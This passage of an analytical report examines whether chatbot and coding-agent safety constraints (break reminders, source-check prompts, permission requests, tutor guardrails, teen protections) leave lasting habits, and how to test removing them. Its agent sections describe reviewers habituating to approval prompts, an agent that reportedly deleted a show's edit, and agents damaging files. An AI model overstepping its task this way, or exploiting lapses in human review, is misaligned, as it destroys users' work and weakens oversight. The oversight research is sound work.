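Companies could measure a reminder's immediate effect fairly easily. They could delay the reminder by a random amount and compare how many people stop chatting in the next ten minutes with and without it. To test for a lasting habit, they would have to switch off a voluntary reminder for a random group of regular users and see whether those people kept taking breaks. The reminders that California and New York require by law would have to stay on there.

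### Approving a coding agent's actions

Coding agents are AI systems that write, edit and run software. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, normally asks for permission before it changes a file or runs a command that could do damage. A programmer may get dozens of these requests in a day, compared with five warnings a day in the app-store experiment.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of the requests. That figure alone does not show that people have stopped reading them. If 95 of every 100 requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 95, and someone who clicked without looking would approve all 100. To tell careful users from careless ones, researchers need to know which requests people should have refused.

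Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) gives better evidence of how people change with experience. New users set Claude Code to approve all actions automatically, in effect removing the constraint, in about 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

Experienced users still supervised the agent. They interrupted it in about 9% of its turns, compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

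If that is right, people can replace a safety constraint with a different kind of care. But programmers may also interrupt an agent for reasons other than safety, such as when it has misunderstood the task or there is a quicker way to do it. Someone who has switched off approval requests also has to interrupt to prevent actions they could otherwise have refused. Interruptions can therefore increase even if the person has become no more watchful.

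The comparison is also between people with different amounts of experience. Those who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident programmers from the start, and many cautious or dissatisfied users may have left long before then. Following the same people over time would remove that difference.

It would still not show whether the early requests taught people to supervise. To find out, Anthropic would have to make some new users approve every action for longer than others, and later give everyone the same settings. In a safe test environment, researchers could then have the agent attempt something harmful, such as deleting files unrelated to the task, and count how many people in each group stopped it in time.

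## Where users differ from learners

Research on scaffolding comes mostly from classrooms, where students have at least nominally agreed to be taught, so it applies to chatbot users only as far as they resemble students. Claude Code's approval requests, for example, were not designed as lessons. A programmer who turns them off may have become better at supervising the tool, or may just be tired of approving each action.

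### What scaffolding takes for granted

In the puzzle study of 1976, the tutor and the child both wanted the pyramid built, and the tutor could see when to hand over more of the work. Scaffolding of this kind depends on four assumptions, which fit other users less well:

| Assumption | Adult using an assistant for work or company | Teenager under parental controls | Person seeking to cause harm |
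|---|---|---|---|
| Helper and user share a goal | Partly, since the user wants a finished task or a conversation | Often disputed | No |
| The user wants to do without the help | Sometimes | The teenager may want the controls gone, whether or not they have learned anything | The person wants the barrier gone |
| Someone judges when the user is ready | Usually nobody | A parent, or a rule based on age | No amount of practice makes the person ready |
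| The user will later do the task alone | Usually with a chatbot still at hand | Yes, as an adult user | This is what the barrier should prevent |

Most adults who use a chatbot do so to get something done. According to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*, personal use grew from 53% of all ChatGPT use in June 2024 to 73% a year later. David Deming, a Harvard economist who worked with OpenAI on the research, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that people like having "an assistant, an adviser, and a guide." Someone who asks for help with a letter to a landlord may not want or need to write the next one alone.

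The same person may still need to use the chatbot carefully once a constraint is gone. If an employer removes a step that made staff check the chatbot's figures, the figures still need checking. If the staff care whether the figures are right, scaffolding could make sense for the checking, even though it doesn't for the letter.

People who talk to a chatbot for company resemble learners less than other users do. A break reminder interrupts the conversation they came for. A teacher succeeds when a pupil can manage alone, but a company that sells chatbot subscriptions may not want its users to need the chatbot less, because it could lose customers.

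Software also can't easily judge whether an adult is ready to lose a constraint. *TutorTrace* (Barron, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even programming tutors usually receive only the student's question. Two students may type the same words when one has spent five minutes debugging and the other none. The researchers built a tutor that could also use data on students' activity in the code editor. In a preliminary classroom comparison, students did no independent work in 20.7% of the intervals between questions when the tutor had this data, and in 50.0% when it did not. A general assistant has no such data when someone asks about a rash or a pension.

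### Teenagers and people who mean harm

Like a learner, a teenager under parental controls will have to manage alone once the controls end. But the parent or the company usually chose the goal, and controls that end on a birthday do so regardless of what the teenager has learned. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, for example, gives users no supervised practice before it stops applying at 18.

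Parents could make such controls more like a scaffold by agreeing on a bedtime limit with the teenager, letting the teenager enforce it for a week, and taking over again if the teenager stayed up chatting. That support would be contingent, and it would give the teenager practice in stopping, which a limit that simply locks the app does not.

For a person who wants to cause harm, friction is only a barrier. Refusing a request or requiring them to explain its purpose may take up their time, and may make a less determined person give up, but they learn nothing worth keeping. Once the barrier is removed, someone who still wants to do harm has no reason to hold back, and may even have learned how to word a request so that it gets through. A low retained share would therefore not count against such a barrier, because its value lies entirely in what it prevents while it is in place.

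People who act on impulse, by contrast, may share the designer's goal once they calm down. Some of the Twitter users who cancelled an angry reply may have been glad of the interruption a minute later. All of these people can also use the same interface. A request to state a purpose might teach a chemistry student to give useful context, annoy a chemist who always does so, and slow down someone planning a poisoning.

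### Students who switched off the guardrails

The assumptions behind scaffolding should hold best for students, yet students often decline support too. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of 885 students switched off an AI tutor's guardrails. The students were taking an introductory programming course and had about a week to write one short program and repair two others. The tutor would explain concepts but not write code. Once a student had started a chat, they could lift that restriction by clicking a button labelled "See Solution".

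| Problems on which students used the button | Students | Average exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 73 |
| One | 160 | 72 |
| Two | 158 | 73 |
| All three | 122 | 66 |

Few students rejected the guardrails altogether. Students used the button roughly a third of the time overall (39% on the first problem, 17% on the second and 38% on the third). Those who were already struggling had more reason to press it, so the lower exam marks in the last row don't show that the button did harm.

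The most common reason for using the button was being stuck or wanting to check an answer. Others were short of time or curious, and some admitted they lacked self-control. One wrote, "don't give us the option to be lazy." Most students who never used it said they wanted to learn by solving the problems themselves. Some felt that looking would be cheating, although the course allowed it.

The study probably overstates how much students disliked the guardrails themselves. The guarded tutor received a student's code but not the problem statement, so students had to explain the task to it. The button sent the model both, so some students may have pressed it to get a better-informed answer or to save typing. The instructions for the first problem also told everyone to ask the tutor to write the code, which it would refuse to do, so the button was an obvious next step.

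Kapoor and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier course in which students said they preferred to work out solutions independently. *Desirable Characteristics for AI Teaching Assistants in Programming Education* (2024) describes that course's assistant, which never wrote solution code, however students phrased the question. Those students could not switch the restriction off, so the course did not test whether they would act on their stated preference.

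### Guidance that students pass over

Students can ignore a chatbot's guidance even when they leave its guardrails on. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, used a language model to score 500 conversations between university students and chatbots. They report that "49.0% ignored guidance", while 20.8% rephrased the question to avoid the guidance and 18.3% asked directly for the answer.

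The 49% is easy to misread as half of all students, or half of all replies. The researchers asked the scoring model to name a strategy only when a reply resisted or bypassed the guidance, so the percentages are probably shares of those replies. Their resistance scores support this reading. A reply that rejected guidance counted as 1 and one that merely bypassed it as 0.5. If the percentages covered all replies to guidance, the average score would be about:

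(0.5 × 0.490) + (0.5 × 0.208) + (1 × 0.183) = 0.53

The actual average was about 0.23, so students resisted or bypassed between a quarter and a half of the chatbots' attempts to guide them, leaving aside replies that the model scored as mixed.

The type of tutor may affect students' resistance. In one biochemistry course, students used a flexible tutor that gave answers when pressed, and later in the semester a stricter one that kept asking questions until they showed understanding. The average resistance score was 0.16 with the flexible tutor and 0.33 with the stricter one. But exams were closer by then, and students may have been in more of a hurry. With the stricter tutor, about 60% of the semester's use fell in a single exam week.

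Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, compared real use with the conversations that developers use to test AI tutors. They scored how far students took up a tutor's questions and hints, from −1 (students chose their own direction) to +1 (students followed the tutor's direction). Average uptake was between 0.59 and 0.80 in the four sets of test conversations, where a language model often played the student. In two chatbots that real students used, the averages were 0.36 and 0.30. A third such chatbot averaged 0.68, but its developers had selected examples of effective use.

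Neagu and colleagues attribute low uptake to a mismatch between the tutor's approach and the student's immediate goal. A student who has been stuck for hours may need an answer rather than another guiding question. Students can also ignore a chatbot without offending anyone. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had only the conversations and did not know each student's goal. They also argue that ignoring guidance isn't always bad for learning, since a student may know better than the tutor what to ask next.

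If the explanation is right, even fewer adults at work should go along with a constraint, because they want the answer more often than they want to learn. Designers who test a constraint on students or simulated users would then overestimate how many people will go along with it.

### Study modes reach the people who choose them

The large chatbot companies offer scaffolding as an option. ChatGPT has a study mode, Gemini has Guided Learning, and Anthropic's Claude has a learning mode. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes the first two as guiding students through questions and short steps, and notes that researchers had not yet systematically evaluated such modes in live classes. None of the three companies appears to have published figures on how many people use its mode.

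*TeachLM* (2025) reports informal tests of all three modes, in which the chatbots also spent practically no time finding out what the student already knew or wanted to achieve. When they did ask, they made little use of the answer.

Users get an ordinary chatbot unless they turn on a study mode. The mode's effect across all users is the share who use it multiplied by its effect on them. For example, if 10% of students turned on a mode that made them 30 percentage points more likely to attempt a problem before asking for help, the gain across all students would be 3 points. If the mode were on by default and 70% left it on, it would need to raise attempts among them by only about 4 points for the same overall gain. The people who turn it on may also need it least. In Kapoor and colleagues' study, students in the lowest quarter of the class were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to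 lift the guardrails on every problem.

Figures from optional AI tutors suggest that use is often low:

- *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) reports that 60.8% of 11,406 students used their course's AI tutor at least once. Those who did had a median of five conversations, and the number of users peaked early in the semester.
- Students in two school districts were supposed to spend an hour a week with an AI reading tutor. According to LA School Report, they averaged about two minutes in one district and five in the other.
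- Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* says that only about 15% of students with access to its AI tutor, Khanmigo, engage with it.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) examined Khanmigo more closely in a two-year school experiment. Almost all students (96%) tried it, so the low figure from Khan Academy must reflect a stricter definition of engagement. But the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Many messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Students' gains in mathematics were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI.

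Students can like a tool and still not choose it. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), students rated interactive AI worked examples favourably when researchers assigned them. When the same students could choose their own materials for a graded homework problem, none relied on the AI examples alone. Most of the EPFL students who had used the prompting form likewise preferred ordinary ChatGPT afterwards.

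Expecting students to use AI can raise use considerably. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) followed three successive years of a computing course. About two-thirds of students used AI for their essays when it was voluntary, and over nine-tenths did when the course expected it. However, each year had different students, and AI use may have been rising anyway. Even if the expectation did raise use, most students were already willing to use AI. Getting them to accept a restriction may be harder.

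Khan Academy has since moved its tutor from the side of the page into the exercises. Its founder, Sal Khan, writes in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, "We had to make productive struggle harder to sidestep." Chalkbeat, an education news site, reports on an experiment with a similar idea, in which a chatbot appeared without being asked and students could move on only after answering correctly. A week later, without AI, these students were slightly more likely than a control group to solve similar problems. This suggests a small gain in skill, but the experiment was closely controlled, took place in a school, and did not test how students later used a chatbot of their own.

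### Leaving for another chatbot

A chatbot's defaults affect users much less when they can open a competitor in another browser tab. Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, asked 132 programming students, each randomly assigned to one of four AI tutors, whether they had used another chatbot during an assignment. None of the tutors would write a complete solution. Two answered briefly and directly, and two were Socratic. One tutor of each kind could see the problem and the student's code.

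Overall, 15% of students had gone elsewhere. The share was highest among students with the Socratic tutor that could see their work, at 23% (7 of 30), compared with 9 to 15% for the other tutors. With so few students, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). The usual complaint was inadequate help, and one student called the tutor "super rigid".

These figures may understate how many people leave, because the students were earning extra credit and were told to use the tutor provided. The researchers also excluded anyone who never used it, so a student who went straight to ChatGPT would not appear in the results.

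Estonia faces the same problem nationally. Its AI Leap programme gives upper secondary students a Socratic learning app. Apolitical reports that the pilot year covered all 154 upper secondary schools and about 20,000 students. Ivo Visak, who leads the programme, told Eesti Elu that competing with the tools students already use at home would be "a pointless effort". A staff member at a Tallinn school that uses a special version of ChatGPT told The Innovator that most students "want to use the programs they already use."

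Outside education, there seems to be little public evidence of where people go when a chatbot becomes more restrictive. A company can see when someone stops using its product, but not whether they start using another.

Departures can also make a constraint seem to leave a lasting habit when it has changed nobody's behavior. Suppose that 40 of every 100 users are already careful. A new constraint annoys 30 of the careless ones so much that they leave. The company then removes the constraint and finds that 40 of the remaining 70 users, or 57%, are careful, compared with 40% in an untreated group that nobody left. The 17-point difference looks like a lasting effect, but it exists only because careless users left.

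### The urge to get a freedom back

People may resist a constraint because it wastes their time or because somebody has imposed it. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed a theory of the second kind of resistance in 1966, which he called reactance. Reactance is the urge to restore a restricted freedom, and it can make the forbidden option more attractive. The theory predicts a stronger urge when the freedom matters to people and when they believed they already had it. A compulsory form should therefore provoke more resistance in people who have used a plain chatbot for years than in people who see the form on their first day.

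Reactance could also make people less careful after a constraint is removed than if they had never had it, which would make the retained share negative. This might be why some EPFL students wrote poorly specified prompts after using the prompt-refinement tutor, but the study had no untreated group and no measure of reactance, so we can't tell.

A workplace experiment comes closer to showing how a required way of using AI affects opinions. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. who had Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The employees worked in pairs and had 30 minutes to write a plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs could use Copilot however they liked. The rest had to discuss the plan on a video call and then have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript.

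| | Free use | Required protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a document | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score of the documents (out of 22) | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Rating of Copilot's helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 3.77 |

After this task, people who had followed the protocol held less favourable beliefs about AI than the other group, by 0.34 standard deviations. Both groups were asked whether AI could be a thinking partner, was worth experimenting with, and improved productivity. Everyone then had some training and did a second task alone, without the protocol. By the end of the day, willingness to experiment had risen by 0.26 points on a five-point scale in the protocol group and had barely changed in the other (−0.02).

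Farach and colleagues think the rise in the protocol group's beliefs was mostly recovery from a bad experience. The group's training, which encouraged people to treat AI as a partner, could also have caused the rise. But the groups' final beliefs did not differ significantly once the researchers adjusted for the protocol group's lower starting point, which fits recovery better.

The experiment does not show that reactance lowered opinions. The researchers did not measure reactance, and the protocol gave people more ordinary reasons to be annoyed. Of the 165 people in the protocol group who described what happened, 77 had been unable to meet their partner on a call, and only 37 had used Copilot together as instructed. All the protocol sessions were in the afternoon and all the others in the morning, so tiredness may have contributed. Nobody answered the questions about beliefs before the first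 task, so the drop is an inference from the gap between the groups.

Ratings of Copilot's helpfulness did not differ significantly, so people may have blamed the procedure more than the tool. The Microsoft panels, by contrast, did lower ratings of the AI itself. If opinions usually recover within hours, a constraint's unpopularity is weak evidence of how people will behave after its removal. Unpopularity matters more while the constraint is on, because that is when people leave.

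### Constraints that people accept

Some people want constraints to help with self-control. They include the student who asked not to have "the option to be lazy" and many of the chess players with a help button. Most people in the phone experiment who could set their own time limits kept them.

What people want can also change during a task. One of Kapoor and colleagues' students, who was submitting the work late, pressed the button to save time but would otherwise have tried the problem first. Such a student might turn on a guarded mode at the start of term and switch it off the night before a deadline. A study mode could delay the change, as the phone app did, so that a student who wanted to switch it off at midnight would have to wait until morning.

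A constraint that people choose also fits more of the assumptions behind scaffolding. Users set the goal and decide when to stop, so they judge their own readiness, though not always well. But a chosen constraint can't protect people who would never choose it, including anyone who means harm.

People may also accept a constraint they did not choose if the chatbot still gives them useful help. In Eastwood and colleagues' experiment, all four tutors refused to write the full solution. Among the tutors that could see the student's work, students rated the direct one 4.27 out of 5 for helping them complete the tasks and the Socratic one 3.53, so much of their dissatisfaction was with the repeated questions rather than the refusal to give an answer.

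Explaining the reason for a constraint might also help, but the evidence is weak. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation, reports that students in a pilot at ten schools enjoyed and trusted the Socratic app more. That account comes from Visak, who has an interest in the programme's success, and students who trust the app at school may still open ordinary ChatGPT at home. A fairer test would give everyone the same restriction, explain it to a random half, and count how many in each half were still using the app a month later.

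## Deciding which safety constraints can be withdrawn, and testing it

Even a constraint that people accept slows them down, so designers have a reason to remove it once people are careful without it. The decision depends on how much of the careful behaviour would last and how much harm the remaining mistakes would do.

### A rule for removal

Suppose an assistant drafts emails and asks the user to confirm the recipient before sending each one. The harmful act is sending an email to the wrong person. A simple rule for removing the confirmation needs five quantities:

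- p0 is the share of emails that go to the wrong person without the constraint.
- p1 is the share that go to the wrong person with it.
- r is the retained share, the part of the constraint's effect that lasts after removal.
- H is the harm from one misdirected email.
- c is the cost of the friction each time, in the same units as H.

After removal, the error rate rises from p1 to p0 − r(p0 − p1), an increase of (1 − r)(p0 − p1). Removal pays when the friction costs more than the extra errors:

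c > (1 − r)(p0 − p1)H

Suppose 2% of emails are misdirected without the confirmation and 1% with it. Each error takes 100 minutes to fix, and each confirmation takes 0.2 minutes (12 seconds). If r is 0.7, removing the confirmation raises the error rate to 1.3%, which adds an average of 0.3 minutes of fixing errors per email, so the designer should keep it. If r is 0.9, removal adds only 0.1 minutes, so the designer should remove it. The break-even value of r is 0.8. The Microsoft experiment's estimate of r was far too imprecise to settle such a choice.

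The other quantities matter as well:

| Version of the example | Cost of removal per email, in minutes | Better choice if friction costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 0.30 | Keep |
| r = 0.9 | 0.10 | Remove |
| r = 0.7, but p1 has risen to 1.5% | 0.15 | Remove |
| r = 0.9, but each error costs 1,000 minutes | 1.00 | Keep |
| r = 0.9, errors 100 times rarer and 100 times worse | 0.10 | Remove, on paper |

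The third row illustrates habituation. People have stopped reading the confirmation, so dropping it removes less protection. But they haven't become more careful, and a rarer or clearer confirmation might work better than none. Designers also have to measure r again once people habituate, because the constraint then has less effect.

Scrutiny can decline over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. They left 22% fewer comments on the code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so some of the extra approvals may have been justified by improvements in the agents' code.

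Rare, severe harms cause a different problem. The last row has the same average cost as the second, but a designer would need enormous amounts of data to learn whether an error happens once in 5,000 emails or once in 10,000. In an average, seconds saved by many people also offset one person's disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased months of work. When a harm is that large and irreversible, the rule favours removal only if r is very close to 1, and no experiment of ordinary size can establish that.

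### Checking sources

A habit could plausibly replace a reminder to check sources. The references stay in the answer after the reminder is removed, so they can cue the habit, and users can often correct a mistake they find later.

The main reason for doubt is that people who rarely find an error have little reason to keep checking, and the remaining errors may be hard to spot. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that errors become harder to detect as AI systems improve, because the output looks more convincing. Rarer errors favour removing the reminder, because it prevents fewer of them, but each error can do as much harm as before. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations that a chatbot had invented. A mistake like that can hurt a client who never saw the chatbot.

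It is therefore reasonable to consider withdrawing a reminder in everyday use, but not where an error could injure someone else. In medical or legal work, software could confirm that each source exists and leave the user to judge whether it supports the claim.

### Taking breaks

People might learn to take breaks unprompted if they tied them to a cue that remains once the interruptions are removed, such as finishing a task. One design in Chen and Gero's collection interrupts users after 20 minutes and gives them the choice to exit or continue. This gives them practice in deciding to stop, but not in noticing how much time has passed.

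The closest evidence comes from a much stronger intervention. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for one day. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group reported spending less time with AI than the one-day group did, by 0.43 standard deviations. But the ChatGPT records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference in time or messages. A comparison of that size would usually detect a difference of about 0.31 standard deviations, so the records would probably have shown a drop as large as the reported one.

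The two-week group was also less lonely at the follow-up, by 0.16 standard deviations, so time away may have some lasting benefit even if chatbot use returns to normal. But two weeks without AI is very different from a ten-minute pause.

A break reminder takes a second to dismiss, so even a small benefit would justify keeping it, and the people who most need a break may be the least able to take one without help. But if everyone dismisses the reminder and continues chatting, it isn't worth keeping. A company could safely test this with most adults by switching off a voluntary reminder for a few weeks, but it should be more careful with people who spend much of the day talking to a companion chatbot.

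### Confirming an agent's irreversible actions

A user's careful habits cannot fully replace a confirmation step before an agent deletes data or sends money. The confirmation gives the user a chance to refuse. Without it, even a careful user may notice the action only after it has happened.

The best argument for removing permission requests is that people review them badly and software may do it better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In August 2026, the company began replacing most of these requests with an automated check that blocks risky actions. It had earlier tested 1,053 paid coders by replacing one request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The coders refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Coders refused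 about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The coders had less to lose than ordinary users, because they were not working on their own projects. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants who judged each action as it came up refused about 60% of the requests that went beyond the task. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, and the decline within sessions is what habituation would produce. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

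Rules that users wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking users for approval each time (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points). However, only 16 people in that analysis wrote rules.

Improving the confirmation prompt is another option. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge an agent's requests. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. With a screen that showed the user's original instructions and the combined effect of the agent's steps, they approved 24% and took 33 seconds.

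If one request in 100 is unsafe, these figures suggest that the fuller screen prevents roughly 0.31 unsafe approvals per 100 requests and adds about 1,690 seconds of reading. That is about an hour and a half for each unsafe approval prevented, which is a short time to spend if it saves a database but a long time if it saves a file that anyone can restore. The screen also made people refuse slightly more harmless requests. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which probably kept people more alert than they would be at work.

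A designer might instead let an agent stop asking once a user has approved the same kind of action many times. That would be fading by performance, but the number of approvals is a poor measure of performance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or deadline pressure rather than growing trust. Too many requests can also lead people to remove the constraint altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking.

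Designers can withdraw confirmations for actions that are easy to undo, as long as an automated check remains. They should keep confirmations for irreversible actions, but show them rarely enough that people read them.

### Protecting minors

Habits are a poor substitute for most protections for minors. Every year, new teenagers start using chatbots without any habits from earlier constraints, and those at greatest risk may be the least likely to form them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a protected version for people who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18. According to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this version reminds teenagers to take breaks more often and bars the chatbot from using romantic language with them.

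A time limit could loosen as a teenager gets better at stopping. But a rule against romantic language restricts the chatbot, and no skill the teenager could practise would make it unnecessary.

Broad restrictions also deprive teenagers of useful help as well as practice, which the rule can easily miss. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues for parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and calls age verification and blanket bans ineffective. That is a good argument for choosing protections narrowly, but it gives no reason to expect teenagers to protect themselves once a safeguard is gone. Other critics doubt the companies more than the restrictions. In *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026), child-safety experts say OpenAI must first prove it can be trusted.

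### A trial with four groups

Source checking is the safest of the four cases in which to test removal. A company could randomly assign consenting adults to four groups and show a reminder beside answers that contain references:

| Group | Weeks 1 to 4 | Weeks 5 to 8 | Weeks 9 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting constraint | Every such answer | Every such answer | Every such answer |
| Abrupt removal | Every such answer | Every such answer | No reminder |
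| Gradual removal | Every such answer | Half of such answers, then a quarter | No reminder |
| No constraint | No reminder | No reminder | No reminder |

From week 9, comparing the abrupt-removal group with the group that never had the constraint would show how much care people had kept. Comparing it with the group that still had the constraint would directly show how much care they had lost through removal, after any habituation. The home energy report experiments had these three groups, but none that lost the reports gradually. Here, the gradual group would see fewer reminders than the abrupt group, so extra reminders could not explain any better results afterwards.

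Logs would record whether people opened a source before they copied or used an answer. The mismatch in Zhao and colleagues' results suggests that questionnaires are not enough. In a follow-up in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026), people still reported saving energy and hot water three months after the messages stopped, but there were no meter readings for that period.

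People can open a source without checking it, so Ibrahim and colleagues propose planting errors in controlled studies and tracking whether people verify them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, did this with 77 people who used a chatbot for quizzes, summaries and travel plans. Some participants hesitated over false information and asked the chatbot about it but still accepted it, so a trial that counted follow-up questions as checking would have misclassified them.

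In weeks 10 and 16, the researchers could give everyone a practice task with several planted errors, since planting errors in people's real work would be unethical, and explain the errors afterwards. In week 17, they could bring the reminder back for the abrupt-removal group. An immediate rise in checking would suggest a production deficiency, meaning that people still knew how to check but didn't do it without the reminder.

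People may also take their careless questions to other AI services. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services and could detect new ChatGPT conversations on any device. With separate consent, a similar extension could leave other services open and record only which ones people visited and for how long. It would miss other services used on a phone, so the researchers would have to ask participants about that use.

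### How many people it needs

For two equal groups and an effect measured in standard deviations, the usual formula gives:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

About 390 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, compared with the 0.74 that the EPFL experiment could detect. Four groups need about 1,570 people who complete the trial. Smaller differences and rare acts need far more:

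| Comparison | Difference to detect | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt removal and no constraint | 0.2 standard deviations | 392 people |
| The same, as one of three main comparisons | 0.2 standard deviations | About 520 people |
| Abrupt removal and lasting constraint | 0.09 standard deviations | About 1,940 people |
| Harmful acts with and without the constraint | 1% and 2% | About 2,300 uses |
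| Harmful acts after removal and with the constraint | 1.3% and 1% | About 19,800 uses |

The second row uses a stricter significance threshold to account for the three comparisons. The third row assumes that the constraint has an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, 70% of which lasts. A trial with 390 people per group could therefore show that a habit remains without showing whether enough of it remains to justify removing the constraint.

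The last row matches the email example with r = 0.7. If each group had 392 people who sent 50 emails each, it would supply almost 20,000 emails. But some people make far more mistakes than others, so 50 emails from one person carry less information than one email each from 50 people. A large chatbot company could still collect enough data in days, while most universities could not.

### Dropout and differential exit

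A trial has to enrol extra people because some will stop supplying data. Zhao and colleagues got follow-up surveys from 442 of their 625 participants, or 71%. At that rate, a trial would have to enrol about 550 people per group to finish with 390. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 37.1% of 1,182 Character.AI users answered the second survey, which suggests that a year-long trial could need more than 1,000 people per group.

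Recruiting extra people makes up for lost numbers but doesn't correct for differential exit, where a constraint makes people more likely to leave one group than another. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 85.9% of the two-week group completed the survey at the end of the intervention, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. More of the two-week group may have stayed because they could earn an $80 bonus for complying, while the others could earn $5.71. An annoying reminder in an ordinary chatbot would probably make people more likely to leave the group that sees it.

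Suppose a trial had the same completion rates, and 50% of the people remaining in the first group checked their sources, compared with 40% in the second. If nobody missing from the first group checked and everyone missing from the second did, the first group would be 12 percentage points behind. Under the opposite assumption, it would be 27 points ahead. Those extremes are unlikely, but they show that missing people could reverse a 10-point difference.

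The researchers should therefore pay every group equally for follow-up tests, including people who have stopped using the chatbot, and analyse everyone in the group they were first assigned to. They should also treat leaving the chatbot as an outcome. Of the 439 people who returned in the Character.AI study, 108 no longer used chatbots, and that study's researchers recorded their use as zero. Researchers should record people who have moved to a competitor separately, because their careless use may have continued there.

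### When to restore the constraint

The researchers need to set a limit on harm before the trial starts. They can take it from the decision rule, under which removing the constraint is worthwhile only while the rise in harmful acts stays below c ÷ H. In the email example, the limit is 0.2 ÷ 100, or 0.2 percentage points. If the error rate in either removal group exceeded the rate in the lasting group by more than this, the company would restore the constraint for everyone who had lost it.

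Someone outside the product team should check the figures every week and restore constraints on weaker evidence than the usual 95% standard, because a false alarm only brings back some friction, while missing a real problem lets harm continue. Anyone who makes a serious mistake should get the constraint back at once but stay in their original group for the analysis. Otherwise the removal groups would lose their worst cases and look safer than they were.

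A limit based on actual harm would come too late for irreversible actions, so researchers can test those actions with simulated commands, as Anthropic did. In studies with minors, researchers should leave essential protections on and compare versions of them, such as a time limit that parents set and one that the teenager helps choose.
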